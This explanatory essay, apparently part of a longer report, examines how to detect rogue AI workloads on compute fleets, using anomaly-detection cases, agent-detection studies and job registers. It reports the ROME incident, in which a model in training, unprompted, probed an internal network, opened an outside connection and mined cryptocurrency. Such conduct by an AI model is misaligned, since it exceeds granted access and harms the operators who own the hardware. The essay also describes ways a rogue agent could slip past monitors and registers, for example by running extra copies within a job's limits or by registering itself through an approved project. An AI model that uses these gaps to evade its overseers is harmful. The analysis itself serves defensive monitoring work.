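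Unusual readings from chips often have ordinary causes. Chen, Chien and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is believing*, looked for machine-learning jobs that run slowly without failing. Their system, Unveil, searches for abnormal hardware readings using only what a cloud operator can measure from outside the customer's job, then compares them with stored fingerprints of known problems. In tests, it recovered a 7% loss of throughput and cut a model's response time by up to 43%.

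Each of those inefficiencies would have been a false alarm to somebody looking for rogue AI. Chen and colleagues also point out that cloud systems are too varied to keep a healthy baseline for every set-up, and an anomaly detector for rogue workloads would have the same trouble deciding what is normal. However, a monitor could run this kind of diagnosis first and discard the anomalies it explains. It should keep any anomaly without an identified cause, because a rogue workload that shares a chip with a permitted job would also slow that job down.

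### Sacramento's search for unusual households

For about a decade, police in Sacramento used electricity records to look for homes where people grew cannabis, which were rare but used a lot of power for lamps. From around 2014, they asked the municipal utility for lists of households with high consumption. According to EFF, a digital-rights group whose lawyers sued on behalf of residents, the threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. The lower figure is an average load of 3.8 kilowatts, the same as in Parshall's example.

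The City of Sacramento (2025) told the court that police had lowered the threshold because growers were switching to more efficient equipment. But the lower threshold also caught more ordinary homes. The utility's analysts acknowledged that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain electricity use at that level, and one analyst had personally used 3,500 kilowatt-hours in the previous month. There would be the same pressure to lower a threshold for rogue AI, because a system of a given ability needs less hardware each year.

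Besides high total consumption, the police asked the utility to look for homes whose use rose and fell in 12-hour or 18-hour cycles, which match the lighting schedules for cannabis plants. EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025), a summary of the records that the residents and the city agreed on, traces one search. In September 2020 the police asked for customers using at least 3,000 kilowatt-hours a month, and the utility returned 2,619 addresses. Removing those outside the city left 970, and after further analysis the utility sent back 76. High consumption alone was clearly a poor reason to suspect anyone, since that analysis ruled out 92% of the city's high users.

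Over the years the utility, which has 650,000 customers, passed more than 33,000 tips to police, EFF reports. Some were probably repeats, since the police asked for new lists several times a year. The city defended the programme by pointing out that nearly 97% of its investigations into illegal growing had begun with utility data. That figure does not measure the programme's precision, which is the share of tips that were correct. If the police had few other sources, the figure would be just as high even if almost every tip were wrong.

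Police sent most flagged homes a letter asking them to correct any violation within 30 days. These letters usually went to households using between 2,800 and 8,000 kilowatt-hours, while heavier users faced further investigation. Other agencies also received tips, and a mistake could be much more serious. EFF describes a man who had never grown cannabis and used a lot of electricity because of a spinal injury. Sheriff's deputies came to his home, demanded to search it and threatened to arrest him when he refused.

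Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that the utility had broken a state confidentiality law, and ordered it to stop giving police lists by zip code unless there was an ongoing investigation. The court rejected the residents' claim under the state constitution and their claims against the city. The ruling concerned households, which have a stronger claim to privacy than data centres. Still, anyone who plans to find undeclared AI chips through utility records should expect a similar objection, that searching every customer because a few might be guilty can be unlawful even if the detector is good.

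### What can still look unusual

These cases support the sceptic's view that unusual activity is weak evidence, but not the conclusion that a rogue AI system will look normal. That conclusion follows only if being AI is the only thing that could expose the system.

| Signal | What might be unusual about a rogue workload | A common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Nobody recognises the job | The person who started it has left |
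| Payment | Nobody is paying, or the money comes from a stolen account | A billing error |
| Network destinations | It contacts addresses that similar jobs never use | A new supplier or a software update |
| Stated purpose | It does something its description doesn't mention | Nobody updated the description |

These differences could remain even if AI made up all the work on a fleet. Whether they are useful depends mostly on what the monitor compares a job with. Suppose that 30% of all permitted jobs on a fleet send data to outside addresses, but only 1 in 2,000 of those declared as offline training do, and that a rogue system hiding in an offline training job would contact an outside address half the time. An outside connection from such a job then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 (50% divided by 30%) when the monitor compares the job with the whole fleet, but 1,000 (50% divided by 0.05%)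 when it compares the job with other offline training jobs.

The same connection is therefore very strong evidence in one comparison but nearly worthless in the other. Kimpson uses the same idea to check a chip's current against its declared work. But narrow groups contain fewer examples. By the rule of three, a monitor would need about 6,000 offline training jobs without a single outside connection to support a rate of 1 in 2,000. The description also has to come from someone other than the rogue system.

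The sceptic's argument would be stronger if it focused on delegation. Canale and Soulis point out that agents act with the privileges of whoever runs them, so a rogue job started by an employee's agent may carry that employee's name and be charged to the right budget. As companies let agents rent chips, buy services and open connections on their own, permitted jobs will also have more unusual owners and destinations. Ownership and payment records could then become much less useful, but because of delegation rather than the spread of AI work.

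### The ROME incident

In the ROME incident, an AI system did unauthorised work among permitted AI work. ROME is a language model that a team affiliated with Alibaba trained to carry out software tasks. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. ROME ran its code inside sandboxes, environments meant to be closed off from other systems.

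The team's report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network or a break-in from outside. That was sensible, because both are much more common than an AI system that starts mining by itself.

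But the violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the firewall's alert times with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with specific episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed it taking the steps that led to the traffic. Those steps were neither requested nor needed for any of its tasks. In one instance, the model had opened a connection to an outside address that could have given someone there remote access to the server. It had also used some of the chips provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency.

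Matching the times of alerts to episodes might have been weak evidence by itself, because if a cluster runs thousands of episodes at once, some are executing code at any given moment and every alert will coincide with at least one. The logs were more convincing because they recorded what the agent had done. A team without these logs might have blocked the traffic and closed the case as a break-in.

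The incident shows that a rogue AI system can stand out among other AI work. Those servers normally ran AI training, and the agent had permission to run on them. Its network traffic revealed it, although the team's training curves had shown no sign of a problem.

The firewall incident is weaker evidence for anomaly detection than it first appears. The firewall flagged policy violations and traffic that looked like mining, which suggests it relied more on fixed rules and pattern matching than on a learned model of normal activity. Mining also isn't AI work. If the agent had used the same chips to run extra copies of itself and made no outside connections, the firewall might have had nothing to flag.

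We also can't calculate an error rate from one case. The team doesn't report how many training episodes involved unauthorised actions, how many of the firewall's other alerts were false alarms, or how long the mining went on before the first alert. Nobody can count the episodes that set off no alert. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of training, so we can learn little from the incident about a system that deliberately tries to hide.

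### Unapproved agents on company computers

Many companies are already trying to find AI agents that nobody approved. Employees usually install these agents for work, so the agents aren't rogue AI in the sense that matters here. They also aren't rare. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people cited by Canale and Soulis, 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules. But telling an unapproved agent from other software is a similar problem to detecting rogue AI, and Canale and Soulis measured how well two approaches do it.

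The researchers ran 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads five times each on a single Windows workstation. The harmless workloads included what they call "behavioural twins", each of which is the same program as an agent except that it talks to a remote service with no AI behind it.

Two rules that looked only at behaviour flagged every twin, so their likelihood ratio for telling an agent from its twin is at most 1. The researchers' own program, Agent Detector, also identifies the service at the other end of the connection, using a 184-entry catalogue of AI services, and checks which AI tools the computer has installed, configured or run. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs.

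Nine harmless workloads are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if all nine were twins, a detector that wrongly flags 28% of twins would have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Canale and Soulis say their test is too small to rank detectors. It is more useful for showing which workloads each kind of evidence can and can't distinguish.

Timing was the main weakness. The detector scans a computer once an hour and can miss an agent that isn't connected during a scan. In the test, about one scan in three caught an agent that worked intermittently. If the scans are independent, eight in a working day would have a 96% chance of catching it at least once. An agent that runs once for a few minutes may be gone before the next scan. Each scan takes only about 0.15 seconds, so a company could scan more often, but that wouldn't help with agents that reach a model through a service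 missing from the catalogue.

These results support the sceptic's claim about behaviour but contradict the one about identity. An agent may behave just like an ordinary program, but it still has to get its answers from a model somewhere. Identifying the model's provider doesn't establish that the agent has permission, because a rogue agent that uses an AI service the company has approved will look approved too.

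When Agent Detector finds an agent, it shows the computer's user a notice that they have to acknowledge, but doesn't block anything. An employee who installed the agent loses a few seconds, while one who knows nothing about it has a reason to report it. A server in a data centre may have nobody to read the notice, so the monitor needs another way to find out whether someone approved the work.

### Keeping a register of permitted jobs

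Allow-listing flags jobs that nobody has registered, rather than jobs that look strange. Suppose a fleet runs 10 million jobs in a month, 10 of them rogue, and its users have registered 99.9% of the legitimate ones. About 10,000 legitimate jobs are unregistered because somebody forgot, made a mistake or was in a hurry. If none of the rogue jobs is registered, allow-listing flags 10,010 jobs. About 1 in 1,000 of these is rogue, compared with a base rate of 1 in a million among all jobs.

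A missing registration works like an alarm with 100% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1,000. That equals Kimpson's best laboratory result and requires no chip measurements. The ratio stays at 1,000 even if every job on the fleet is AI.

A job in the pool is still almost certainly legitimate, so an operator shouldn't shut it down without checking. But the pool is small enough to search. A team of 20 analysts, each clearing 30 cases a day, could get through it in 17 working days, and in most cases they would only have to find the job's owner and ask. The owner can then register the job so that it isn't flagged again next month. A power-meter detector has no equivalent way to exclude permitted work that looks like training.

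The benefit depends on how complete the register is and how many rogue jobs get into it. The next table gives the base rate in the pool for different combinations of the two.

| Share of legitimate jobs registered | No rogue job is registered | 5 of the 10 are registered | 9 of the 10 are registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
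| 99.99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |

When rogue jobs are registered, the base rate in the pool falls, and searches of the pool miss those jobs. In the last column, a perfect search of the pool finds one rogue job and misses nine. Those nine are among roughly 10 million registered jobs that investigators now have less reason to examine, so random inspections should include registered jobs.

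Registration must be hard to obtain falsely, but this makes it harder to register every legitimate job. If any logged-in account can register a job automatically, a registration proves only that a person or agent had access to an account. If a person must approve each job, 10 million jobs a month at one minute each would occupy about 1,000 people full time. A company would more likely have people approve projects and let each project's jobs inherit the approval. That keeps the work manageable, but a rogue system that gets into an approved project can register its own jobs.

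The register may also become less complete over time. Canale and Soulis argue that agents leave behind scripts and automations that nobody approved, some of which are agents themselves. In their model, unapproved software grows exponentially once such tools multiply faster than the organisation retires them. This growth is modelled rather than measured, but it would severely weaken allow-listing. If registration fell from 99.9% to 99%, the same total number of jobs would include ten times as many unregistered ones. Even if registration stayed at 99.9%, the number of unregistered jobs would rise as fast as the total.

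Old registrations also cause trouble. Most of the exclusions in Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's study of detection rules were still in force after three years, and registrations could similarly easily outlive their projects. Giving each registration an expiry date would prevent this, but some legitimate jobs would drop off the register when their owners forgot to renew.

Allow-listing is easiest for a company that controls its own cluster, because the software that assigns jobs to chips can block unregistered jobs. A cloud provider could ask its customers to register their jobs, but it would have to trust their descriptions. No register covers all the world's AI chips, and a rogue workload on undeclared chips wouldn't be among the workloads being screened.

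A register of jobs wouldn't reveal a rogue workload inside a registered job. ROME's unauthorised mining happened within a training run that its developers had started, so a register would have listed the run as permitted. To catch a case like this, each registration has to state what the job may do, such as how many chips it can use, how long it can run and which addresses it can contact. The monitor can then look for departures from that description, which is a much narrower kind of anomaly detection than searching a whole fleet for anything odd. A training run with no permission to contact outside addresses would violate its registration the first time it contacted one. The monitor would still miss an agent that ran extra copies of itself within the job's limits and contacted only permitted addresses.
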